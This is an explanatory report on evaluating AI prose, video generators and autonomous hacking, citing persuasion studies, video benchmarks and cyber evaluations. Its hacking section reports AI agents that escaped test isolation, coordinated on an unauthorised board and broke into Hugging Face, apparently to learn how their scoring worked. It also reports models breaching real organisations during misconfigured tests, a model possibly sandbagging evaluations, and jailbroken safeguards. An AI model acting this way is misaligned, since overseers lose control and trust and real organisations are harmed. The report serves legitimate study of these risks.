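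A high score on GDPval doesn't necessarily mean that a model writes good prose. On plain-text tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons and GPT-5 won 22%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Claude won 46% with PDFs and 48% with slides. The Decoder suggests that neat formatting and strong visuals earn points even when the content is no better. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than the other tasks, so the subject matter may explain part of the gap.

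One experiment in GDPval supports the point about formatting. GPT-5 received a general instruction to check its work, look at its pages as images and avoid wordiness. With no change to the model, the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and experts preferred its work five percentage points more often. Some of the gain may have come from fewer errors or tighter writing, but a good part of what GDPval measures is whether a document looks professional. This is reasonable for an employer, since clients also notice how a document looks.

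GDPval also supplies everything the writer needs to know. At work, someone first has to find out who will read a memo and what those readers already know. The models did worse when OpenAI gave them less context.

### Persuasion

The best evidence about how machine writing affects readers comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford, two other universities and AISI. They registered their plans in advance and ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations, in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model arguing for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking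 to a person. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other persuaders came from a fundraising firm or had done well in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

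| Human persuaders | People | Conversations | Change in agreement compared with control | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 993 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 1,081 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
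| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the model and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The lead in that row compares models and people within the same experiment. Measured the same way, the models' lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching, so the gap narrowed but didn't close. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

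The models won largely by writing more. They averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters and argued about as well as some of the best debaters in the world. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12, and across the groups this number predicted persuasive effect very well.

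Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. Judging writing by its effect on people can therefore reward work that an expert marker would reject.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. This is the basis for the claim that AI was more than three times as effective. The difference of 14.7 pence is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1, but the ratio is not, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from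 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their opinions, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

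The experiments used text, where writing quickly is an advantage, and paid volunteers willing to talk to a stranger for 15 minutes. A canvasser at the door, or a friend, might do much better. On the other hand, Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the newest models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, several times.

### Fiction and essays

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked MFA-trained writers and three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. In one condition, the models got the same instructions as the writers. In the other, which covered 30 authors, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of the author it had to imitate. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 general readers compared machine and human passages blind,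 making 10,920 judgments in all.

| Share of comparisons in which readers chose the machine's passage | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted models, quality of writing | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model, quality of writing | 58% | 70% |

The shares for prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which make the gap look larger. When trained readers judged quality, they chose the human passages a little under three times as often as the machine's. The paper reports an odds ratio of 0.13 and describes it as roughly an eightfold preference for the human passages. That ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human's, which squares the ordinary odds when readers must pick one of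 two passages.

With ordinary instructions, the models of 2024 wrote passages that general readers liked and trained readers mostly rejected. After one of these models was fine-tuned, at a median cost of $81 per author, MFA-trained readers preferred its passages to those by trained writers. These readers had also written the human passages, though none judged their own, so any loyalty to colleagues would have favored the human passages.

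However, the study leaves out much of a writer's work. The researchers supplied detailed content for each passage, and the model imitated someone else's style. A 450-word passage is also too short to show whether a plot holds together. The researchers wrote in 2025 that models could not sustain coherence, theme and plot over thousands of words on their own, but they expected this to change.

Opinions of the newest models' prose vary widely. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called Gemini 4 Neon "great at writing" in November 2026. The same issue of thezvi that quotes him calls AI systems still "remarkably bad" at it. The journalist Kelsey Piper also finds it very hard to get good prose out of models, but in her tests with detective fiction, Astra was far better than the other models. Machine-written work has won a few minor literary prizes. A prize shows that one piece,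 probably chosen by a person from many drafts, impressed judges who may not have known what machine prose looks like.

Most complaints about AI prose concern its habits. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research that found clichés, purple prose and unnecessary exposition in AI-written fiction, and less variety across stories when people write with AI. They also quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat" and points out that great characters and plots are none of these things. OpenAI advertises GPT-6.2 Astra's documents as reading "less like AI", with less filler and fewer generic takeaways, implying that earlier models' documents had these problems.

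Piper's experiment suggests how both camps could be right. She gave models the lead-up to a scene from an obscure detective novel that they could not recite. She found that they wrote better when she asked them to predict what came next than when she asked them to write, because a request to write brought on their usual mannerisms. Fine-tuning seems to work similarly, by moving a model away from its default style. If so, models can write considerably better than they usually do, and most readers have seen only the default. But this was one person's informal experiment, and reducing mannerisms in a single scene doesn't stop models from writing stories that are too alike. Blind comparisons can miss that problem, because a story can win them even if many others have the same ending.

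### How well people and software recognise machine text

In 2025, detection software was very good at recognising the default style but nearly useless against the fine-tuned model. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero.

| Passages flagged as machine-written | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 97% | 91% |
| Fine-tuned model | 3% | 0% |

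Pangram flagged none of the human passages, and the researchers preferred it because GPTZero had a higher false-alarm rate. Even a low rate matters when most texts are human. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written. A detector that catches 97% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text would flag 97 machine essays and nine human ones. If the machine-written essays all came from a fine-tuned model that the detector catches only 3% of the time, it would flag three of them and the same nine human ones, so three quarters of the accused students would be innocent.

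These rates are for models from 2024. A company that trains its models to sound less like AI may also make them harder to detect, so the 97% needs to be measured again before anyone applies it to Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2.

The evidence about human readers is less direct. In the fiction study, MFA-trained readers were much less likely to choose prompted passages that Pangram scored as machine-like, so they seem to have noticed some of the same features. General readers were far less sensitive to them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants rated the models about 7.5 points more human-like, on a 100-point scale, when the models wrote short messages at human speed, though they did not ask participants to guess whether their partner was a machine. In a live chat, the length and timing of messages may reveal a model as much as its wording does.

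### A small test of a model's prose

Someone who wants to know whether a model can write well enough for a particular purpose could run a test like this one:

1. Collect 20 briefs from people who need the texts, at the length they need.
2. Pay a competent writer to complete each brief, and give the model the same brief and sources.
3. Have the model write five drafts of each piece. Keep the first, and have someone who won't be judging pick the best of the five.
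4. Remove the names and use the same layout for every text, but leave the wording alone. Show readers the human text beside one of the machine's, in random order.
5. Use at least five readers from the intended audience. Ask which text they would use and whether each is good enough to use without editing. At the very end, ask which one they think a machine wrote.
6. Have an expert check the facts, and have another reader go through all 20 machine texts in a row to look for repeated phrases, openings and structures.

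Five readers and 20 briefs make 100 judgments per set of drafts, but they cover only 20 pieces of writing. If most readers prefer the machine's version for 10 of the 20 briefs, the 95% Wilson interval for its win rate runs from 30% to 70%. A test of this size can identify a model that is much worse or much better than the human writers, but telling a 60% preference from an even split takes roughly 200 briefs. If readers can usually guess which draft the machine wrote, the test wasn't really blind, and their opinion of AI may have affected their choices.

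Evaluations should report results for first drafts and best drafts separately because they can differ greatly. If each draft had a 27% chance of beating the human text, as with the prompted models and trained readers above, five independent drafts would include at least one winner 79% of the time. Drafts from the same model tend to be similar, so the gain is probably smaller in practice. The first-draft score shows what a user gets from a single request. The best-draft score also depends on who chose the draft, so the report should include how long they took to choose.

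## Making video

Like prose, video has no automatic test of quality, so testers mostly rely on what viewers prefer. With video, though, they can also film a real event, such as a ball rolling into a row of dominoes, and compare a generated clip with the recording. This is useful because a clip can look completely real and still show something that could not happen.

### How a generator turns noise into a clip

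Companies publish little about their closed video models, but most open ones use diffusion, a method in which a network learns to remove noise from video.

A 15-second clip at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels) and 24 frames a second contains almost a billion colour values. A smaller network, called an encoder, first compresses the clip. Open models typically shrink height and width by a factor of eight and time by a factor of four, and keep 16 numbers for each remaining position. That leaves about 21 million numbers, one 48th of the original. The main model then cuts the compressed video into patches, each covering a small square of the picture for a few frames, and handles them much as a language model handles tokens. This clip would have about 324,000 patches.

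In training, the computer mixes random noise into the compressed clip, and the network learns to estimate that noise. If z is the compressed clip, ε is the noise and t is the noise level, from 0 to 1, the noisy clip is z_t = (1 − t)z + tε. Training looks for the network that makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise, and θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The guidance, c, is a text description, an image or both. The squared double bars add up the squared errors over every number in the clip, and E averages this sum over many clips, noise samples and noise levels.

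Suppose z is a single number, 2, with ε equal to −1 and t equal to 0.6. The network receives 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. If it estimates the noise as −0.9, its squared error is 0.01. The clean value implied by that estimate is (0.2 + 0.54)/0.4, or 1.85, which is fairly close to the true value of 2. Many newer models estimate ε − z instead, which contains the same information.

To make a clip, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, removes a little of it and repeats, often a few dozen times. Many models make two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerate the difference so that the clip follows the prompt more closely. A decoder then turns the result into frames. Different starting noise gives a different clip, so the same prompt can produce both good and bad clips.

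The same process can also produce sound. The Chinese company Sand.ai reports in its launch post, *MAGI-2* (2026), that its model handles text, video and audio in one sequence, so speech and lip movements develop together. The alternative is to make a silent clip and have another model add sound. On *VABench* (2026), a benchmark for video with sound, three 2025 models with built-in sound scored 2.4 to 2.6 for speech clarity, while silent models with added sound scored 1.9 to 2.2.

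The training objective has no term for objects, weight or force, so a network learns from its training videos that dropped cups fall. If a cup passes through the edge of a table for three frames, only a few patches are wrong, and the total error hardly changes. This probably explains why visual polish has improved faster than physical accuracy.

### The systems of late 2026

OpenAI's first Sora, shown in February 2024, made silent clips of up to a minute. Google's Veo 3 generated video with speech and sound effects in May 2025, and OpenAI's Sora 2 did the same in September. Both companies had lost their lead by June 2026, when two Chinese models, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0, scored more than 100 rating points above Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*.

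Two November releases, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and Sand.ai's MAGI-2, show what current systems offer. Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) and Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) describe Google's model. Sand.ai's post and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Sand.ai 发布视频生成模型 MAGI-2，1080P 每秒 0.5 元*, describe MAGI-2, and the news report also gives its price.

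| | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | MAGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 3 to 15 seconds | 4 to 30 seconds |
| Resolution | 720p, with upscaling to 1080p or 4K | 1080p after upscaling |
| Sound | Dialogue, with separate control of each speaker | Dialogue, effects, background sound and music |
| Reference material | Images, audio cues and motion clips of up to 3 seconds | Up to 10 images, 5 videos and 5 audio clips |
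| Camera | Continuous moves such as flythroughs and orbits | Single takes, or cuts at times the user sets |
| Price per second | $0.07 at 720p | 0.5 yuan (about $0.07) at 1080p |

Reference material gives the user control over how characters look. Many different women would fit a text prompt such as "a woman in a green coat", and the model may draw a new one for each shot. A photograph shows the model which face and coat to use.

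Access also differs from text models, where free users rarely get to use the best system. Anyone with a Google account can make 15-second clips with Omni 1.2 Flash in the Google Vids editor at no extra cost. But Sand.ai is giving strategic partners first access to the MAGI-2 API, while individual creators can use the model through another company's product.

### What viewers' votes measure

The most common way to rank video models is by blind votes between two clips made from the same input. A statistical model then turns the votes into Elo ratings. On the usual scale, a model with rating A beats one with rating B with probability

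P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Only the differences between ratings matter, so a leaderboard fixes one model's rating as a reference point. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which compares models that animate a still image and add sound, sets Kling 3.0 Pro's rating at 1000. These ratings are from late October 2026, and the prices are for a minute of 1080p video.

| Model | Maker | Rating (95% interval) | Price per minute |
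|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | 1140 (1124 to 1156) | $4.80 |
| FLUX 3 Max | Black Forest Labs | 1138 (1123 to 1153) | $2.55 |
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 1138 (1121 to 1155) | $34.12 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Google | 1132 (1115 to 1149) | $9.12 |
| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | 1127 (1111 to 1143) | $12.00 |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | 1028 (1011 to 1045) | $24.00 |

The top five are effectively tied. FLUX 3 Max and Seedance 2.5 have the same rating, though one costs 13 times as much as the other. MiniMax H3 is rated 112 points above Veo 3.1, which was released in January. That is a clear improvement in under a year, but with a gap of that size, viewers would still choose the older model's clip about 34% of the time.

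Since then, different models have led two leaderboards. Omni 1.2 Flash led the video ranking on Arena, a public voting site, with 1540 points in the last full week of November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). MAGI-2 took first place among image-to-video models at Artificial Analysis, according to 智东西's *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026). Omni's 1540 points can't be compared with the ratings in the table because each leaderboard has its own voters, prompts and reference point.

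A voter sees only one finished clip from each model, so the vote doesn't measure how many clips from the same prompt would have been unusable, or whether the model could keep a character's face the same across 20 shots. A voter may also prefer the prettier clip even if only the other one followed the instructions. A high rating is a reason for an advertiser to try a model, but it is weak evidence that the model will put the right label on a bottle in every frame.

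Automatic scores cost less than votes and measure narrower things. VBench, a widely used suite, uses software to check separate qualities, such as flicker, smoothness of motion and whether the subject looks the same from frame to frame. A nearly motionless clip scores very well on consistency, so VBench also measures the amount of movement, and users must read the scores together. General scores may barely differ between models. In VABench, every system scored between 3.6 and 3.9 for the artistry of clips made from text, even though the systems' speech differed noticeably.

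### Whether people can tell generated video from real video

If a viewer labels equal numbers of real and generated clips, guessing gives 50% accuracy. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined 56 papers with about 86,000 participants across text, images, sound and video. Average accuracy for video was 57%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 67%, so the pooled result was compatible with guessing. However, much of that research used face swaps, and all of it predates the current generators.

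*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) used a much larger set of clips. Three reviewers judged each of 16,038 generated clips from nine sources, mixed with 1,812 real ones. They correctly labelled the generated clips 60.3% of the time, and the rate varied widely between generators. This figure is similar to the previous one but isn't directly comparable, because reviewers could also answer "Uncertain", which counted as wrong, and could look at a sheet of 16 still frames.

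About 90% of the videos were generated, so 50% is not the chance level. A reviewer who called every video generated would have caught every fake and been right about 90% of the time overall. A reviewer who labelled 60% of all videos "Generated" at random would also have caught about 60% of the fakes. The figure shows that reviewers missed many generated clips even when they had time to look closely. Measuring their skill also requires knowing how often they called real videos fake.

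The choice of clips matters as much as the number of viewers. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) collected 3,132 judgments from 87 people, but the judgments covered only 18 generated clips, made with three techniques on three themes. That averages two clips per combination, so one badly made clip could change the result for a whole technique.

*Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) has a fairer design. The researchers gave a generator the first frame and description of a real video, so both versions showed the same scene. They cropped out visible watermarks, and no participant saw both versions. Participants also had to explain what looked unrealistic, which helps separate detection from lucky guesses.

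People's confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), 973 people each judged 18 videos, half of them generated, and overconfidence was associated with willingness to share. One person's score on 18 videos is weak evidence, since someone guessing at random would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time.

All these participants knew that some of the videos were AI-generated. Someone scrolling through a feed usually isn't looking for fakes and would probably miss more of them. But that person may know who posted the clip and can check whether anyone else filmed the event.

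### Tests of physical consistency

Physics-IQ compares generated video with real footage. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed and colleagues (2025) filmed each of 66 small experiments, such as objects colliding or liquids spreading, twice from three angles. A model receives the start of a recording and generates the next five seconds. Software then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos. A score of 100% means that the generated video matches the real one as closely as the two real takes match each other.

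The best model scored under 30% on physical accuracy. Sora scored lowest, even though its clips were the hardest to recognise as generated. These models are now two generations old, so we can infer little from their scores about the systems of late 2026. The finding that realistic clips can have inaccurate physics is more likely to hold for newer systems, and it is a good reason not to treat preference votes as evidence about physics.

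*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the Physics-IQ benchmark and refined 57.6% of its samples and over a third of its prompts. It then ranked six models on both versions. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.46, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. About four of the 15 pairs of models therefore changed order. A buyer who used the original benchmark to choose between two similar models could easily have chosen the wrong one.

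Even a repaired version has a problem, because it compares a clip with only one recording. A model given only a still frame may not be able to determine how fast a ball is moving, so it could generate a physically possible roll that differs from the filmed one and lose points.

VideoPhy-2 (Bansal et al., 2025) avoids this problem by having people judge whether clips generated from prompts for 200 kinds of action match their prompts and obey common-sense physics. The best model met both criteria on only 22% of the hard prompts. Errors often involved conservation laws, for example when an object gained or lost material. But raters can miss subtle violations, so a clip that looks plausible may still show a ball bouncing the wrong distance. That error is acceptable in an advertisement but not in video used to train a robot.

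*SciWorldBench* (2026) extends this kind of testing to scientific experiments. None of these tests covers a whole scene with dialogue, several characters and a plot, so a model that does well on tests of falling blocks could still put a character's coffee cup in the wrong hand after a cut.

### What still goes wrong

Google has reason to make its product look good, but it acknowledges, according to Mediasat, that Omni 1.2 Flash still struggles with fast sports, complex physics and rapid changes in the script. Sport is a demanding test of contact and cause because bodies and a ball touch only for a moment, and everything afterwards depends on that contact. Anyone who plays tennis will notice a ball that leaves the racket in the wrong direction.

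Objects seem to change or vanish within a single clip less often than they used to. 智东西 tested MAGI-2 before release with a 30-second scene in which an astronaut floats through a space station, calls his daughter on a screen and reaches out to touch it. His suit and badge stayed the same, and a red sticker on the girl's forehead and a photograph clipped beside the screen stayed in place through several changes of framing. The testers saw no broken limbs or sudden jumps. But this is only one scene, and it suits the technology because a weightless man hardly touches anything and few viewers know exactly how he should move.

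Longer scenes are harder because the user has to join clips together. Many tools extend a clip by generating a continuation from its end, and the model can keep only what appears there. Earlier models used only the final second, according to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, while Omni 1.1, released in August, could use up to ten seconds. Suppose the camera leaves a blue vase, stays on a face for 12 seconds and returns. The vase is outside even the longer window, so the model has to invent it again and may make it green. Small changes in a face or the lighting can also build up, because each continuation copies the errors of the previous one. Reference images help by giving the model a fixed original to match.

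### Why one prompt underrates the tools

Professionals generate many takes and keep the good ones, while someone who tries a single prompt in a consumer app sees only one. In June 2025 the filmmaker PJ Accetturo used Veo 3 to make a commercial for Kalshi, a company that runs betting markets on real events, and it aired during the NBA Finals. He said he needed 300 to 400 generations to get 15 usable clips, and that the job took one person two or three days and cost about $2,000.

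Roughly one take in 23 was good enough. Someone who judged Veo 3 by a single take would have seen a failure by this standard about 96% of the time, while viewers of the commercial saw only the successes. The commercial was also deliberately absurd, so viewers might have taken a strange movement as part of the joke. They would have been less forgiving of one in a film about a surgeon at work.

Takes have since become very cheap. If Accetturo made 350 eight-second clips, they totaled 2,800 seconds of video. That much video would cost $196 at Omni 1.2 Flash's price for 720p and about $1,600 at Seedance 2.5's listed price. Newer models probably also waste fewer takes. At the lower price, the main expense is the labor of writing the prompts and watching 47 minutes of clips to find 15 good ones.

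Editing reduces the waste further, because the user can fix a wrong detail instead of throwing away the take. With Omni 1.2 Flash, a user can draft a shot at 360p, choose the best take, replace the background or change the lighting with a follow-up prompt, and upscale only the version that goes into the film. The user still has to decide what each shot should show, supply pictures of the characters and products, and cut the clips together with sound that continues across the cuts. Most of the difference between a casual clip and a broadcast commercial comes from that work, since the same model may have generated both.

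## Breaking into servers

Breaking into a server means taking control of someone else's computer. Unlike with prose or video, software can check whether a break-in succeeded, so companies can train models on practice attacks much as they train them on code. There is also a record of real incidents, though much of what the public knows about them comes from the companies that made the models.

### The stages of an intrusion

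An attacker who wants to steal a company's customer records starts by finding a weakness, such as a flaw in the software behind the company's website or a password that an employee has also used elsewhere. The attacker uses that weakness to get control of one machine or account, usually an unimportant one, and then moves to other machines and more powerful accounts until one of them can open the records. The final step is copying the records, though in another attack it could be changing data or shutting machines down.

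Models have completed all four stages without help in a simulated network built by AISI. The record on real systems is patchier.

| Stage | AISI's simulated network | Real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness | Completed | Completed, for example in the Firefox browser |
| Getting in | Completed | Completed at Hugging Face and three other organisations, during tests that went wrong |
| Widening access | Completed | A model helped human attackers plan it in an espionage campaign |
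| Reaching the target | Completed in some attempts | A model handled data in the same campaign, under human direction |

### Finding flaws

The best outside evidence concerns the first stage, because the maker of the software can check each reported flaw. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved security customers can use, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. The count is OpenAI's, and PYMNTS cites no confirmation from Mozilla. To confirm it, Mozilla would have to reproduce the flaws, agree that they are serious and check that no two reports describe the same fault. The number of false alarms also matters, because finding 81 real flaws among 100 reports would save engineers more work than finding them among 5,000.

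The claims about Claude are better supported on this point, since a Mozilla engineer has publicly vouched for what it finds in Firefox. Another outside check comes from HackerOne, a service that companies use to pay people who report flaws to them. The security company XBOW says that its AI agent reached first place on HackerOne's leaderboard, where expert researchers had usually led. A system that works around the clock can submit far more reports than a person can, so first place doesn't mean that the agent is the most skilled.

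Finding a flaw is easier than turning it into a working exploit. Irregular, a company that tests models' attack skills, reported figures on both in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, written around the end of 2025. On Cybench, a public set of security puzzles, the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Models may have seen some of those puzzles in training, so Irregular also keeps private tasks. The hardest of these require a model to combine several flaws or work out how an undocumented system communicates. Success on them was near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. These figures are averages over the best models at the time, and the harnesses also changed, so better models explain only part of the rise.

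### AISI's 32-step attack

AISI sorts its security tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. In 2025, models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. That year AISI also tested the first model that could complete tasks requiring more than ten years' experience. These tasks are separate, though, and an intrusion requires doing many of them in the right order.

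AISI's cyber range tests the whole sequence of an attack, in 32 steps from first exploring a simulated company network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and in six of ten when AISI tested it again. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, or to show that Mythos Preview had really improved by the second test.

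The completion rate also doesn't show how close the failed attempts came to finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one mistake ended the attempt, a model would have to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to complete 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% of the time to complete 60%. Under the same assumptions, an expert who stepped in once, where the model got stuck, would raise the completion rate from 30% to about 67%. A model that usually fails on its own could therefore be very useful to an attacker who knows what to do when it gets stuck.

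The later result also suggests that models are improving faster than AISI's minimum estimate, though it comes from a single attack on a single network. AISI's 50% horizon for security tasks was a little over an hour in mid-2025, and AISI estimated that it doubled at least every eight months. At exactly that pace, it would have reached about two and a half hours by spring 2026. If success fell with task length as gradually as METR found for Claude Opus 4.5 on software tasks, a model with that horizon would complete a 20-hour attack about 23% of the time. At that success rate, three completions in ten attempts would be unremarkable, but six or more would happen only about 1% of the time.

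The range has no active defenders, so a model is not penalized for clumsy attempts that would set off alarms in a real company. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step, only 19% of attackers would get through all 32 steps unnoticed. With a 60% completion rate, the success rate would be about 12%. Defenders would also make retrying harder, since a company that has caught one attempt will probably close the way in.

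A range also differs from a real network because its builders made sure that a route to the end exists. A model can therefore succeed if it keeps looking, whereas a well-run company may have left no such route. Real networks are also full of old machines, odd settings and irrelevant files. However, a criminal can try thousands of companies and needs only one with weak defences, and some small companies have nobody watching their networks.

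Evidence about the newest models is less specific. In a review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card, thezvi reports that AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier for cybersecurity, but that Irregular's tests showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. thezvi also saw signs that the model may have held back in some of AISI's work, in which case the model's results there would understate its ability.

### What happened on real networks

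In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, labelled GTG-1002, in which attackers had used its model Claude. According to Irregular, the attackers built software around the model, which helped them explore their targets, develop exploits, plan how to move between machines and handle data. People chose the targets, checked the model's output and made the key decisions. The checks were needed because the model sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist or misdescribed the data it had found.

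Anthropic established these facts about the use of its own model, Claude. It could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, but presumably saw much less of what they did with other tools. Even so, the campaign is good evidence that a model from 2025 could speed up a skilled team. It doesn't show that the model could have run the operation, or that unskilled attackers could have done the same.

People were much less involved in the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents had been working on a security evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

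METR published an independent investigation on 26 August, the same day as reports by OpenAI and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. People had built the test and its faulty isolation, but according to METR, the agents picked the target and organised the work themselves.

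The attack is strong evidence that current agents can get into a real company without a person directing them. It is weaker evidence of what a single agent can do, because hundreds took part, and few attackers could afford to run that many. It also doesn't provide a success rate, since a count of break-ins leaves out the organisations that agents tried and failed to enter.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during security evaluations dating back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only internally. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. People had asked the models to attack practice targets but had misconfigured the tests, so the attacks reached real targets. Reuters reported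 in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

Anthropic established these facts too. They show that methods the models used in a test also worked on systems that nobody had prepared for testing, which partly answers the objection that practice networks are artificial. They are weaker evidence of intent than the Hugging Face attack, because a model told to attack a practice network may not realise it has left that network, but this hardly matters when assessing the models' ability.

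### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI rates the dangerous abilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework, whose highest level is Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It could find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. Or it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so its later decisions may be based on different wording.

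On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also meet the threshold, according to the system card that thezvi quotes. Sol is OpenAI's everyday model, so the rating no longer applies only to its most expensive system.

The rating is OpenAI's own judgment of the model's ability before safeguards. OpenAI might like the publicity of having a very powerful model, but the rating also commits it to burdensome restrictions. The label can't show how far GPT-6.2 has moved beyond GPT-6, because there is no level above Critical. thezvi read the tests as showing a moderate gain. Anthropic and Google use their own scales, so the lack of a "Critical" label on a Claude or Gemini model doesn't indicate whether it is weaker.

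AISI's range doesn't test whether a model meets OpenAI's definition. A model could complete all 32 steps against an undefended network and still fail against the well-defended targets that the definition requires. A model that is excellent at finding unknown flaws in hardened software might still fail to navigate a large network.

### With safeguards and without

A model with Critical abilities may still refuse to help a member of the public break into anything. OpenAI's system card says that, at launch, only a separately approved group called Daybreak Red would get a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI monitors even that group's use and restricts the most dangerous help.

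Safeguards can also fail. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak, which means wording requests to get past the safeguards. It adjusted what the models refuse, which thezvi thinks solved only part of the problem. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. A large increase in effort will stop most casual attackers but may not stop a government with a skilled team and a few weeks to work.

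Attackers can also use open models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's filters. AISI's report, citing outside data from 2025, put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap also held for security work, open models would match Mythos Preview's spring abilities sometime between late summer and the end of 2026. This projection relies on general measures of ability, and a test of an open model on the range would be much better evidence.

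Irregular's 60% on hard tasks in late 2025 does reflect what customers could get, because it came entirely from publicly available models. Paying customers may have more trouble getting that kind of help now.

### The sceptical case, and what has changed since

Irregular concluded around the end of 2025 that models could not yet carry out intrusions fully autonomously. It thought they were good at tactics, such as writing a correct command, reading a log or suggesting what to look at next, but bad at strategy. They lost track of the network's layout and of what they had already tried, drifted away from the goal over thousands of actions, and often failed to adapt when a route was blocked. People still had to set the goals and correct mistakes.

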